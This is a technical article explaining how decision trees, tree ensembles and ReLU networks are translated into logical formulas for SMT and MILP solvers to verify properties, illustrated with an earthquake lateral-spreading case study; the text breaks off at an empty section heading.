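# Converting trained neural networks and decision trees into logical formulas: how the translation works and what it costs

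## What it means to turn a trained model into a formula

A regression model is a function that predicts a number. A computer finds it by fitting it to examples, each of which pairs an input, usually a list of measurements, with the output that some unknown process gave for it. Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the task as extrapolation, which means using the known pairs to construct a function that comes as close as possible to the unknown one on other inputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the predictions fit the examples well enough. After training, the parameters are fixed, so the model is an ordinary mathematical function that one can write down and reason about like any other.

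Three kinds of regression model matter here. A decision tree sends an input through a series of comparisons, such as "temperature below 40", until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which has a constant output. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. A polynomial adds multiples of powers and products of the inputs, as in 3 + 2a − 0.5ab. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation function. The most common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

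### The model formula

A logical formula is a statement with variables that becomes true or false once the variables have values. The *model formula* of a trained model has variables for an input x and an output y, and it is true exactly when the model outputs y on x. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024), in *SMLP*, write it as M(p, x) = y, where p stands for settings that an engineer chooses in advance and x only for inputs that the environment supplies later.

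Take the smallest possible model, y = 2x + 1. Its model formula is that same equation, read as a claim about a pair of numbers. The claim is true for x = 0 and y = 1, and for x = 1 and y = 3. It is false for x = 1 and y = 2. A tree with one comparison, which outputs 1 when x is below 0.5 and 3 otherwise, needs some logic as well as arithmetic:

(x < 0.5 and y = 1) or (x ≥ 0.5 and y = 3)

A program that runs a model works only from input to output. A formula relates the input x and the output y without a direction, so one can fix y and look for an x that fits, or restrict both and ask whether any pair still satisfies the formula. These questions have the same form for y = 2x + 1, where a schoolchild can answer them, and for a sum of a hundred trees, where nobody can answer them by hand.

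The word "exactly" in the definition rules out both extra and missing pairs. Extra pairs could lead to false alarms about outputs that the model never gives. Missing pairs would be worse, because a proof based on the formula could overlook something the model does.

### Asking about every input

People usually translate a model into a formula to check that a property holds for all inputs in some range, for example that a predicted dose never exceeds a limit or that a predicted risk never falls when the hazard grows. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, so it can check the property by searching for an input in the range that lacks it. If no such input exists, the property holds. The query joins three parts with "and": the range of the inputs, the model formula, and the negation of the property.

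For y = 2x + 1 with x between 0 and 1, the property "y is at most 3" gives this query:

```
0 ≤ x ≤ 1   and   y = 2x + 1   and   y > 3
```

The second and third parts together require 2x + 1 > 3, hence x > 1, which the first part rules out. No assignment works, so the solver returns *unsat*, for unsatisfiable. This proves the property for all the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 without testing any of them.

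Now change the property to "y is at most 2.5":

```
0 ≤ x ≤ 1   and   y = 2x + 1   and   y > 2.5
```

This time the arithmetic requires only x > 0.75, which the range allows. The solver returns *sat*, for satisfiable, along with values that make the formula true, such as x = 0.9 and y = 2.8. The input x = 0.9 is a *counterexample*. The solver could have returned any x above 0.75 and up to 1, so the counterexample may not be the worst failure or a typical one. Anyone can check it by running the model on 0.9. An unsat answer has no such easy check, so anyone relying on it has to trust both the solver and the formula.

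Without the range, the first property is false, since x = 2 gives 5, so the proof covers only inputs within the range. If somebody mistypes the range so that no number satisfies it, every query comes back unsat and every property looks proved. A prudent first step is to run the range and the model formula alone and check that the answer is sat.

The method is the same for large models. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied it to predictions of earthquake damage. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of the ground toward a river bank or other open edge when shaking softens wet soil. Kumar trained an ensemble of 100 trees on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures shaking as a fraction of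 gravity, g. One property Kumar checked was that the model should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge under shaking weaker than 0.35 g. Kumar queried a solver for a site within the input ranges that met both conditions but where the model still predicted spreading. The solver found one at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, where the model gave a 54% probability of spreading.

Some properties compare two inputs, such as "stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk." The query for this property contains two copies of the model formula, with equal values for every input except shaking.

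### SMT solvers and MILP solvers

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* decides whether some assignment of values to variables makes a formula true, where the formula combines true/false logic with theories such as arithmetic. In Kumar's example, "a + b > 10 and a < 0", a solver can deduce that b exceeds 10 and return, for instance, a = −1 and b = 12. If a formula contains an "or", the solver may have to consider the alternatives separately, which is called a *case split*. A model with many conditions can require a great many case splits.

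The arithmetic is harder when variables multiply each other. SMT-LIB's *Logics*, which catalogues formula classes in the common input language for these solvers, separates the two cases. *Linear real arithmetic* allows sums, multiplication by constants and comparisons over the real numbers. *Nonlinear real arithmetic* also allows products of variables, such as ab or a². Trees and ReLU networks need only linear arithmetic, while polynomials of degree two or more need nonlinear arithmetic. A network whose activation function contains an exponential falls outside both classes.

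Mixed-integer linear programming (*MILP*) can answer the same questions by optimisation. A MILP problem consists of linear constraints that must all hold, some variables that must be whole numbers, and a quantity to maximise or minimise. It has no "or", but a variable restricted to 0 and 1 can express one by switching constraints on and off. For the toy model, a MILP solver would maximise y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = 2x + 1. The maximum is 3, at x = 1, which settles both properties because y never exceeds 3 but does exceed 2.5.

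Such a method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it answers every question of the given kind. Completeness matters because a tool that never gave an answer would be sound but useless. SMT solvers can offer both for linear real arithmetic. Kumar notes that the solver always terminates on such formulas, but this puts no useful limit on how long it takes. In the same study, one query took 0.19 seconds and another, on a different kind of tree model, took 1,331 seconds. Soundness is also conditional. Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that complete methods for neural networks are usually sound for calculations on real numbers, whereas the actual computation rounds.

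### What testing on samples can miss

People usually check a model by running it on many inputs and looking at the results. A bad result proves that the model can fail, just as a counterexample from a solver does, but even a million good results don't show how the model behaves on inputs that weren't tested.

Kumar compared grid search with an SMT solver on the 2.5 km property. A grid with 200 values for each of the four inputs gives 1.6 billion points. Evaluating the model on all of them took 184 seconds and found no violation, even though more than 32 million of the points met the conditions on distance and shaking. The SMT solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds. The violations were on almost flat ground, in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open edge that was narrower than one grid step. So thin a strip may hardly matter in practice for this property, but the grid search could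 not have shown how thin it was or whether there was a wider one elsewhere.

An average error can be misleading in a similar way. Pulina and Tacchella trained a small network, with three neurons in its middle layer, to predict the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from its six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, the hand stayed within 0.35 m of the centre. The estimated error on new inputs was 0.024 m, which they considered very satisfactory for this kind of network. Their solver-based tool still found inputs for which the network predicted positions beyond 0.35 m, and others beyond 0.55 m. The tightest bound they could prove was 0.575 m. For one input, the network predicted 0.484 m, while a simulator of the robot gave 0.17 m.

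Unlike a solver, however, testing runs the program that people will actually use and, if the test data come from measurements, also compares its predictions with reality.

### Three errors between the formula and the world

An unsat answer means that no assignment of values satisfies the formula. Whether the result also applies beyond the formula depends on how well the formula agrees with the trained model as an exact mathematical function, the program that runs the model, and the real system that produced the data.

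```
real system --(model error)-- trained model --(encoding error)-- formula
                                    |
                             (rounding error)
                                    |
                             running program
```

An *encoding error* is a difference between the formula and the trained model. Suppose someone translates y = 2x + 1 as y = 2x, forgetting the 1. The query for "y is at most 2.5" then comes back unsat, and the solver has "proved" something false. This kind of error is easy to make. XGBoost, the library Kumar used to build the ensemble, stores a starting constant apart from the trees, and omitting it shifts every score by the same amount. Kumar ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm that the scores agreed. This is a good safeguard for sat answers, but an unsat answer provides no input to run, so one also has to compare the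 formula and model on sample inputs.

Some encodings are deliberately approximate. Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the graph of their network's smooth activation function in a row of boxes, so the formula allowed every output of the network and some others. A property proved for all the outputs the formula allows also holds for the network. A counterexample may be spurious, so it has to be checked on the network itself.

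A *rounding error* is the difference between a result in exact real arithmetic and the finite-precision result computed by the program that runs the model. A proof in exact arithmetic that y never exceeds 3 does not rule out the program returning 3.0000002. Deployed networks compute in floating point, the standard machine format for fractional numbers, but most verification tools ignore rounding errors, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). The rounding errors were very small in the three ordinarily trained image classifiers that Murray examined.

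A *model error* is a difference between the trained model and the real system it was fitted to. How much it matters depends on the question. Kumar wanted to know whether the model itself respects some basic expectations about soil and shaking, and says that the guarantee covers the model and not the physical system. An engineer may instead use the model as a *surrogate*, a stand-in for a system that is too slow or too complicated to analyse directly. The question is then about the system, so the model error matters for every answer. No solver can remove it, because the formula contains nothing about the system beyond what the model learned from the data.

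### Origins

Polynomials are the oldest of the three kinds of model in this line of work. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson, colleagues at the British chemical company ICI, published what Penn State's *A Quick History of the Design of Experiments (DOE)* calls the key paper in response surface designs. Box later explained in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* (1999) that when little is known about how a response depends on several factors, a polynomial of degree one or two may still approximate it usefully within a limited region. Box and Wilson fitted such polynomials to experimental results to find better operating conditions.

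Researchers applied solvers to trained models much later. Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks, the 2010 work on the robot. Tools that accept several kinds of model followed. One is SMLP (Symbolic Machine Learning Prover), an open-source program that trains trees, polynomials and neural networks on a table of data and translates them into formulas for an SMT solver. Brauße and colleagues explain in the manual that the user lists the variables, their ranges and the assertions to check in a specification file. Intel uses SMLP to analyse and optimise hardware at the analog level, where signals vary continuously, on problems with about 5 to 20 variables. SMLP can also search for settings that still meet the requirements after small disturbances.

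## Decision trees and tree ensembles as if-then-else formulas

A decision tree is the easiest trained model to turn into a formula because it consists only of conditions and constants. It can be written as a formula in several ways, which differ in length and in which solvers accept them. The small tree below is the example for each. It comes from Kumar's study of lateral spreading, where it illustrates the method. The input g is the groundwater depth in metres, and p is the peak ground acceleration.

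```
g < 2.5 ?
  yes:  p < 0.42 ?    yes: 0.3     no: 0.5
  no:   p < 0.42 ?    yes: −0.1    no: 0.05
```

The tree has four leaves and depth 2, so an input passes at most two comparisons before it reaches a leaf. The output is a score. If it is positive, the probability is above 50% and the model predicts spreading.

### A disjunction of paths

Exactly one path leads from the top of the tree to each leaf. The conditions on that path, joined by "and" with the leaf's output, make one clause, and joining the clauses of all the leaves by "or" gives the model formula. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, built their tool VeriGB on this encoding. For the example tree it gives:

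```
(g < 2.5  and  p < 0.42  and  y = 0.3)    or
(g < 2.5  and  p ≥ 0.42  and  y = 0.5)    or
(g ≥ 2.5  and  p < 0.42  and  y = −0.1)   or
(g ≥ 2.5  and  p ≥ 0.42  and  y = 0.05)
```

At g = 5.5 and p = 0.45, only the conditions in the last clause hold, so the formula is true exactly when y = 0.05.

The formula is exact if it is true for every input-output pair the tree produces and for no others. Each condition is either true or false at any input, so every input reaches some leaf, and that leaf's clause is true when y is the leaf's output. The formula therefore misses no pairs. It could include an extra pair only if the same input satisfied the path conditions of two leaves with different outputs. Einziger and colleagues prove in a short lemma that this cannot happen. The paths to two different leaves split at some node, so one clause contains that node's condition and the other contains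 its negation. No input satisfies both, so exactly one clause is true whenever the formula is.

By the same lemma, a tree can also be written as implications, such as "if g < 2.5 and p < 0.42, then y = 0.3", joined by "and" instead of "or". *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) encodes trees this way. For any input, the if-part of exactly one implication holds, so that implication alone determines y.

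### A nested if-then-else term

An if-then-else term If(c, a, b) equals a when the condition c is true and b when it is false. Terms can contain other terms, so one equation can hold a whole tree:

```
y = If(g < 2.5,  If(p < 0.42, 0.3, 0.5),  If(p < 0.42, −0.1, 0.05))
```

Kumar produces these terms with a recursive procedure of a few lines. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's constant. At any other node, it translates the two subtrees and combines them in an if-then-else term with the node's condition.

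The translation is exact. A leaf's term is correct because it is the leaf's constant. If the terms for both subtrees of a node are correct, the node's term is also correct, because its condition selects the same subtree in the term as in the tree. Repeating this step up to the root shows that the term for the whole tree is correct.

### Linear constraints with zero-one variables

MILP solvers accept neither "or" nor if-then-else, so the conditions have to become numbers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use a variable that is 1 when a condition is true and 0 when it is false, and another variable for each leaf. In the example, let q1 stand for "g < 2.5" and q2 for "p < 0.42". Let m1 to m4, all between 0 and 1, stand for the leaves in the order in which the path formula lists them. The constraints are:

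```
m1 + m2 + m3 + m4 = 1
m1 + m2 = q1 = 1 − (m3 + m4)
m1 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − m2
m3 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − m4
y = 0.3·m1 + 0.5·m2 − 0.1·m3 + 0.05·m4
```

With deep groundwater and strong shaking, q1 = 0 and q2 = 0. The second line then forces m1 and m2 to 0, and the fourth forces m3 to 0. The first line leaves m4 = 1, so y = 0.05, which is the tree's output. In any tree, the value of the condition at each node on the way down forces the variables of all leaves on the wrong side to 0, until a single leaf remains and its variable has to be 1. The leaf variables come out as 0 or 1 even without a constraint that they be whole numbers, so the solver has fewer variables whose values it has to try out.

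The condition "p < 0.42" occurs twice in the tree but needs only one variable. Different conditions on the same input need an extra constraint. If another node tested "g < 5", with variable q3, the formula would need q1 ≤ q3, because a depth below 2.5 is also below 5. An input with K different thresholds needs K − 1 such inequalities.

The inputs g and p do not occur in these constraints. Once the solver has chosen which conditions hold, any input consistent with those choices works, here any g of at least 2.5 with any p of at least 0.42. This was enough for Kantchelian and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change to an input that flips its classification and could express the size of the change through the condition variables. Other problems need the inputs in the constraints. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (Turner, 2025) gives the example of a wine maker who buys grapes from 35 vineyards and wants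 the blends with the best predicted quality. Each input to the model is then a mixture of the vineyards' values, so it must satisfy a linear constraint.

Turner's software therefore uses one zero-one variable per leaf and requires the conditions on a leaf's path to hold if its variable is 1. This version can be inaccurate near thresholds because MILP solvers have no strict inequalities and tolerate tiny violations. At an input of 4.999999999 and a threshold of 5, the solver may take either branch, and the two outputs can be far apart. Keeping inputs a small distance away from every threshold avoids this, but the formula then excludes some inputs that the model accepts, and a problem whose only solution lies on a threshold appears to have none. SMT solvers treat "<" and "≥" exactly, so neither the path formula nor the nested term has this problem.

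SMT solvers can also work with a variable for every node. *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) gives each node a true/false variable that is true exactly when the variable of the node above it is true and the condition on the branch between them holds. The top node's variable is always true. In the example, the variable for the leaf 0.05 is true exactly when the variable for the right-hand inner node is true and p ≥ 0.42.

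### How long the formulas get

Let a tree have L leaves and depth d. Each path has at most d comparisons, so the path formula has at most L·d comparisons. The nested term contains each of the tree's L − 1 comparisons once.

| Encoding | Any tree | Example tree | Full tree of depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction of paths | up to L·d comparisons | 8 | 160 |
| Nested if-then-else | L − 1 comparisons | 3 | 31 |
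| Linear constraints, condition variables | up to L − 1 | 2 | up to 31 |
| Linear constraints, leaf variables | L | 4 | 32 |

There are two linear constraints for each inner node and one for the sum of the leaf variables, plus the inequalities that order the thresholds. Each leaf variable appears once for every node above it, so the constraints' total length is again about L·d. The nested term is the shortest, but for a single tree the differences hardly matter.

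Checking a property of a single tree doesn't require a solver. To check that the example tree never predicts spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, one can discard the two of its four leaves whose conditions contradict g > 5 and look at the outputs of the other two. These are −0.1 and 0.05, so the property fails. The work grows in proportion to the length of the path formula. A property that compares two inputs, such as "stronger shaking never lowers the score", requires checking only every pair of leaves, about a thousand pairs for a full tree of depth 5.

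### Sums of trees

The formula of an ensemble gives every tree an output variable of its own, joins the formulas of the trees by "and", and adds one equation for the sum. Kumar's worked example uses the tree above together with a smaller one that depends on ℓ, the distance to the nearest open edge in kilometres. The property is again that the model should not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, so the query asks for a site that breaks it:

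```
g > 5                                                                and
y1 = If(g < 2.5, If(p < 0.42, 0.3, 0.5), If(p < 0.42, −0.1, 0.05))   and
y2 = If(ℓ < 1.0, 0.2, −0.3)                                          and
y1 + y2 > 0
```

Since g > 5 excludes g < 2.5, y1 can only be −0.1 or 0.05. The sum is 0.1 or 0.25 if y2 = 0.2, and −0.4 or −0.25 if y2 = −0.3. The solver returns sat, and Kumar gives g = 5.5, ℓ = 0.5 and p = 0.45 as a possible counterexample, with a score of 0.25. The four sums also show that this toy model breaks the property at every site that has deep groundwater and is less than 1 km from an open edge, however weak the shaking. If the query also required ℓ ≥ 1, the largest possible sum would be −0.25 and the solver would return unsat.

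The two trees have six leaves between them but eight combinations of one leaf from each. The conditions on the paths to the chosen leaves define a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit for each input feature. Zhao and colleagues state as a lemma that the boxes of different combinations never overlap, that together they cover the whole input space, and that the output is constant within each box. Their example has trees with three, four and two leaves, which makes nine leaves and 24 combinations. Another tree with four leaves would add four leaves to the formula but quadruple the number of combinations to 96.

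Many combinations of leaves are empty, because one tree may require p < 0.42 while another requires p ≥ 0.48. Cutting the range of each input at every threshold the trees use for it produces a grid. The output is constant within each cell, and there are at most as many non-empty combinations as cells. Kumar's ensemble has 100 trees of depth 5 with 2,380 leaves in total, and therefore 2,280 comparisons on four inputs. A grid with that many cuts has at most about 10¹¹ cells, whereas the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree could be as high as 10¹³⁷. At the speed of Kumar's grid search, evaluating one point in each cell would take a little over three hours. With ten inputs and the same number of comparisons, the limit would be about 4 × 10²³ cells, too many for any computer to evaluate.

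A solver can't avoid checking combinations of leaves by treating the trees one at a time, because the trees share their inputs. Suppose one tree outputs 1 when x < 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and another does the opposite. Each tree's maximum is 1, and so is their sum for every x. Adding the separate maxima gives 2, which is only an upper bound, and this bound gets looser the more the trees conflict.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive output is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every ensemble unless P = NP. The proof translates 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into an ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three parts, such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes an input,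 with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes a tree with three comparisons and four leaves. The leaf reached when all three parts of the clause are false outputs minus the number of clauses, and the other three leaves output 1. With 13 clauses, an input that makes every clause true gets a total of 13, but if even one clause is false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble can therefore give a positive output exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

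The trees in this proof have only four leaves each, so the problem remains hard even when every tree is small. The hardness comes from having many trees that share many inputs. When the number of inputs is fixed, the number of cells in the grid grows only polynomially with the number of trees.

Ensembles trained in practice can be much easier to check. Einziger and colleagues trained models of house prices on about 22,000 sales, with 50 to 500 trees each. For 200 houses, they asked whether changing the six inputs for floor area by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by $100,000 or more. The solver answered every query within ten minutes for models with fewer than 500 trees, and 84% of them for models with 500. These queries are easier partly because they allow only inputs close to a known one, which rules out many leaves before the solver starts. With images of handwritten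 digits, though, many queries ran out of time on ensembles of 100 trees with a depth of 8 or 10.

### Checking a model of lateral spreading

Kumar's queries cover almost the whole range of the data, with 7,289 of the 7,291 Christchurch sites inside the limits, and only four inputs keep them manageable. Kumar checked four properties:

- Groundwater: the model predicts no spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
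- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- Distance: the model predicts no spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge under shaking weaker than 0.35 g.
- Flat ground: the same as distance, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

Every model that has the distance property also has the flat-ground property. Kumar included the weaker flat-ground property to see whether a violation persists where spreading is least plausible. Only four training sites meet the conditions of the distance property, and only one meets those of the flat-ground property. No spreading occurred at any of these sites.

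Kumar encoded the ensemble as a sum of 100 nested terms, with thresholds in the same 32-bit format as the model. Checking one property typically took under 5 seconds. The ensemble violated all four properties, and the solver found each counterexample within a second. One was a site with groundwater at 5.001 m and a predicted probability of 52%. Another was a pair of inputs for which raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. The groundwater property failed at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m, not only at 5 m.

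Kumar then retrained the ensemble with XGBoost's monotone constraints, which stop the score from rising, or from falling, as a given input grows. The constraints kept the score from falling as shaking grew stronger, and from rising as groundwater got deeper or the distance to the edge increased. The solver took 480 seconds to prove the shaking property for the new model, returning unsat on the direct query, which contains two copies of the ensemble.

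Checking each of the 100 trees separately gave the same result in 0.6 seconds total. If two sites differ only in shaking, and no tree gives a lower output for the site with stronger shaking, then the sum of the trees' outputs cannot be lower for that site either. The constant that the library adds to the sum is the same for both sites, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The 100 unsat answers, one per tree, therefore prove the property for the ensemble, and none of the queries involves combinations of leaves from different trees.

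The shortcut works in one direction only. One tree might fall by 0.1 at p = 0.42 while another rises by 0.2 at the same point, so the sum rises even though the first tree fails the check. When a single tree fails, the ensemble may still have the property, and one has to go back to the direct query. In Kumar's case every tree passed because the constraints apply to each tree during training. The other three properties can't be checked one tree at a time, because they limit the total score and other trees can outweigh one tree's positive output.

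#### The additive model

Kumar also checked an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model designed for people to read. It adds up one function for each input and one for each pair of inputs. Each function is a table of constants, which a person can plot and which translates into if-then-else terms just as a tree does. After Kumar merged neighbouring entries with equal values, the four one-input functions took about 2,900 if-then-else nodes and the six two-input functions took about 23,400, roughly 26,000 in total. This is about eleven times the number of leaves in the tree ensemble, so the model that is easier to read has the longer formula. The slow query of 1,331 seconds checked the distance property of this model and needed a specialised solver for linear arithmetic. It returned a counterexample at 2.52 km, with a predicted probability of 53%.

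Kumar checked the shaking property of these additive models by looking for drops in the separate functions, and counts the unconstrained model as violating it because its shaking function had 272 decreasing segments. These drops do not prove that the sum drops, since the functions of two inputs might offset them. However, a separate test found that the total score of the unconstrained additive models fell with stronger shaking in 116 of 120 sampled soil profiles.

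#### What compliance cost in accuracy

| Model | Test accuracy | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble, unconstrained | 82.5% | all four |
| Tree ensemble, monotone constraints | 69.3% | groundwater, distance, flat ground |
| Additive model, unconstrained | 80.1% | all four |
| Additive model, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | groundwater, distance, flat ground |
| Additive model, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | groundwater |

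The training constraints caused the drop of 10 to 13 percentage points in accuracy, because they forbid patterns that help predict the Christchurch data. Formula size was not the cause, since turning a model into a formula leaves its predictions unchanged, and the solver received the most accurate model in the table whole. The loss is large, given that always predicting "no spreading" would be right for the 58% of sites that did not spread. None of the 33 variants Kumar trained combined an accuracy above 80% with all four properties. These results cover one earthquake and two kinds of model, and the loss may be smaller on other data.

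Even the most constrained model breaks the groundwater property, though barely, with a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m. Monotone constraints fix which way the score moves but not its level. The score can fall steadily with groundwater depth and still be above zero at 5 m if the site is close to an open edge and the shaking is strong.

Engineers often examine such models with SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from the inputs. Kumar applied it to another counterexample to the groundwater property, a site with groundwater at 5.65 m and a predicted probability of 91%. Distance contributed +1.67 to the score, shaking +0.61 and slope +0.52, while groundwater came last with −0.12. An engineer who reads this list sees a plausible prediction, and nothing in the list shows that the model violates the property.

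The formula can also explain a prediction by identifying inputs that guarantee it. One can fix some inputs at the site's values, leave the rest free, and ask the solver for a case in which the model does not predict spreading. If the answer is unsat, the fixed inputs guarantee the prediction. The test is then repeated, freeing one more input each time and fixing it again if the answer is no longer unsat. This leaves a set of fixed inputs, none of which can be freed without losing the guarantee.

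### Solvers built for trees

A general SMT solver has no special methods for trees, whereas specialised tools search the combinations of leaves directly. Veritas, presented in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), looks for the input with the largest output. It builds combinations one tree at a time and drops a combination as soon as no input can reach all its leaves. For each partial combination, it adds the outputs of the chosen leaves to an optimistic estimate for the remaining trees. The estimate is the sum of each remaining tree's largest leaf output, counting only leaves that some input can reach together with all the chosen ones. Veritas always extends the combination with the highest total.

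In the two-tree example with g > 5, the partial combination with 0.05 from the first tree has an estimated total of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, and the one with −0.1 has an estimated total of 0.1. Veritas would extend the combination with the estimate of 0.25, reach a complete combination with an output of 0.25, and stop. The other combination could not do better, because the estimates are never too low. On large ensembles, this can let the search skip most combinations.

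The search is also useful when it doesn't finish. The highest total among the open combinations is an upper limit on the model's output. If this limit falls below zero, no input in the range gets a positive score, and the property is proved without finding the exact maximum. To get a lower limit as well, Veritas gives less weight to the optimistic estimates and so completes combinations sooner. Every completed combination contains real inputs, so if its output is positive, those inputs are counterexamples. The same search can maximise the difference between the outputs for two inputs, which covers properties such as monotonicity and fairness. Devos and colleagues report speed-ups of orders of magnitude over the best earlier methods, and tighter limits where no method found the exact answer. The problem remains NP-complete, so this search will also be too slow for some ensembles.

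VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, is another specialised tool. Its authors built it for safety-critical autonomous systems.

### Counting violations

A counterexample shows that a property fails, but not how often. Two recent methods measure the extent of the failure. BoxQTE, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, measures unfairness in models that classify people, for instance as good or bad credit risks. A violation is a pair of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as age, and get different classifications. BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find two boxes of inputs that contain such a pair, computes the region of affected inputs, excludes the pair of boxes and repeats the search. The volumes of the regions give the share of all possible inputs that violations affect. If time runs out, the boxes examined so far still give upper and lower limits on this share.

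On ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 test settings, taking 131 seconds on average. Competing methods finished at most nine within the ten-minute limit. In one credit model, changing the age altered the outcome for about 0.04% of inputs. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 such inputs in an hour, while BoxQTE located the regions containing them and sampled almost a million in 32 seconds. Larger ensembles are harder to handle because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with ensemble size.

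*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts cells of the threshold grid instead of measuring volume. One of its examples has two trees and two inputs with two thresholds each, so the grid has nine cells. In two of them, with outputs of −15 and 70, moving the sensitive input across one threshold changes the output by more than 80. For larger ensembles, the paper's tool, XCount, estimates the count to within 10% with 90% confidence. On 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount solved 1,552 within half an hour each, and the next best tool solved 721.

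Neither number is the probability that a violation will occur in use. Counting cells gives a thin sliver as much weight as a wide region, and measuring the share of volume treats all inputs as equally likely, although real people and sites cluster. One remedy is to look for violations only near the data, as Varshney and colleagues (2026) do with a combination of MILP and SMT. According to Kumar, their method scales to ensembles of 800 trees.

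## ReLU networks as linear constraints with case splits

Unlike a tree ensemble, which consists of conditions and constants, a neural network is mostly arithmetic. Each neuron's weighted sum is a linear equation, and only ReLU involves a choice. If the sum is positive, the neuron is *active* and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. The model formula therefore needs only linear constraints and one "or" per neuron. Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh can't be split into linear cases, so they need other methods.

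Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

```
z1 = 2·x1 − x2          a1 = ReLU(z1)
z2 = x1 + x2 − 3        a2 = ReLU(z2)
y  = a1 − a2 + 0.5
```

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the sums are 2 and −2. The first neuron outputs 2, the second outputs 0, and y = 2.5.

### The formula for an SMT solver

Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, give the standard encoding. Each neuron gets two variables, one for its sum and one for its output. For the small network, the formula is:

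```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1   and   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1                       and
z1 = 2·x1 − x2   and   z2 = x1 + x2 − 3             and
((z1 ≥ 0 and a1 = z1)  or  (z1 < 0 and a1 = 0))     and
((z2 ≥ 0 and a2 = z2)  or  (z2 < 0 and a2 = 0))     and
y = a1 − a2 + 0.5
```

For any input, the only y that satisfies this formula is the network's output, so the formula is exact. The input fixes z1 and z2 through the equations. For each neuron, only one side of the "or" agrees with the sign of the sum, and that side fixes the neuron's output. In a deeper network, the outputs of each layer fix the sums of the next.

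Two neurons with two cases each make four combinations, but bounding their sums rules out half of them. The sum z2 is at most −1, reached at x1 = x2 = 1, so the second neuron is inactive for every allowed input and a2 = 0 can replace its "or". Such a neuron is called *stable*. The sum z1 ranges from −1 to 2, so the first neuron is *unstable* and keeps its case split.

To check that y never exceeds 2, the query adds y > 2 to the formula. In the inactive case, y is 0.5, which contradicts the query. In the active case, y = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5, which exceeds 2 whenever 2x1 − x2 exceeds 1.5. The solver returns sat, for instance with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 2.5. If the query is y > 2.6 instead, the active case requires 2x1 − x2 > 2.1, but 2x1 − x2 is at most 2. Both cases fail, so the solver returns unsat.

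### Why every neuron gets its own variables

The formula contains each weight of the network once, plus a few symbols per neuron, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is a common test case. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50, for a total of 13,305 parameters. Its formula has 300 case splits and about as many numbers as the network has parameters.

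Substituting each layer into the next would remove the intermediate variables and relate x to y directly, but every neuron would then repeat the expressions for all neurons in the layer before it. Written out this way, the formula for a single ACAS Xu output would contain 50⁶, or about 16 billion, copies of first-layer neuron expressions. Software that stores repeated expressions only once avoids this, but storing an expression under a name amounts to giving it a variable.

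Another option is to list the regions of the input space on which the network is linear, much like listing the paths of a tree. The small network has two regions: y = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5 where 2x1 ≥ x2, and y = 0.5 elsewhere. Each region belongs to an *activation pattern*, which records which neurons are active. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns. In a typical network, most of these occur for no input, but the number that do occur can also grow exponentially.

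For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying the function to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles their number. After 20 applications, the network has 40 neurons and more than a million linear pieces. A list needs an entry for every piece, while the formula with variables for each neuron needs only 40 case splits. The number of grid cells in a tree ensemble stays manageable when there are few inputs, but a network's depth can multiply the pieces even with a single input, as in this example.

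### The formula for a MILP solver

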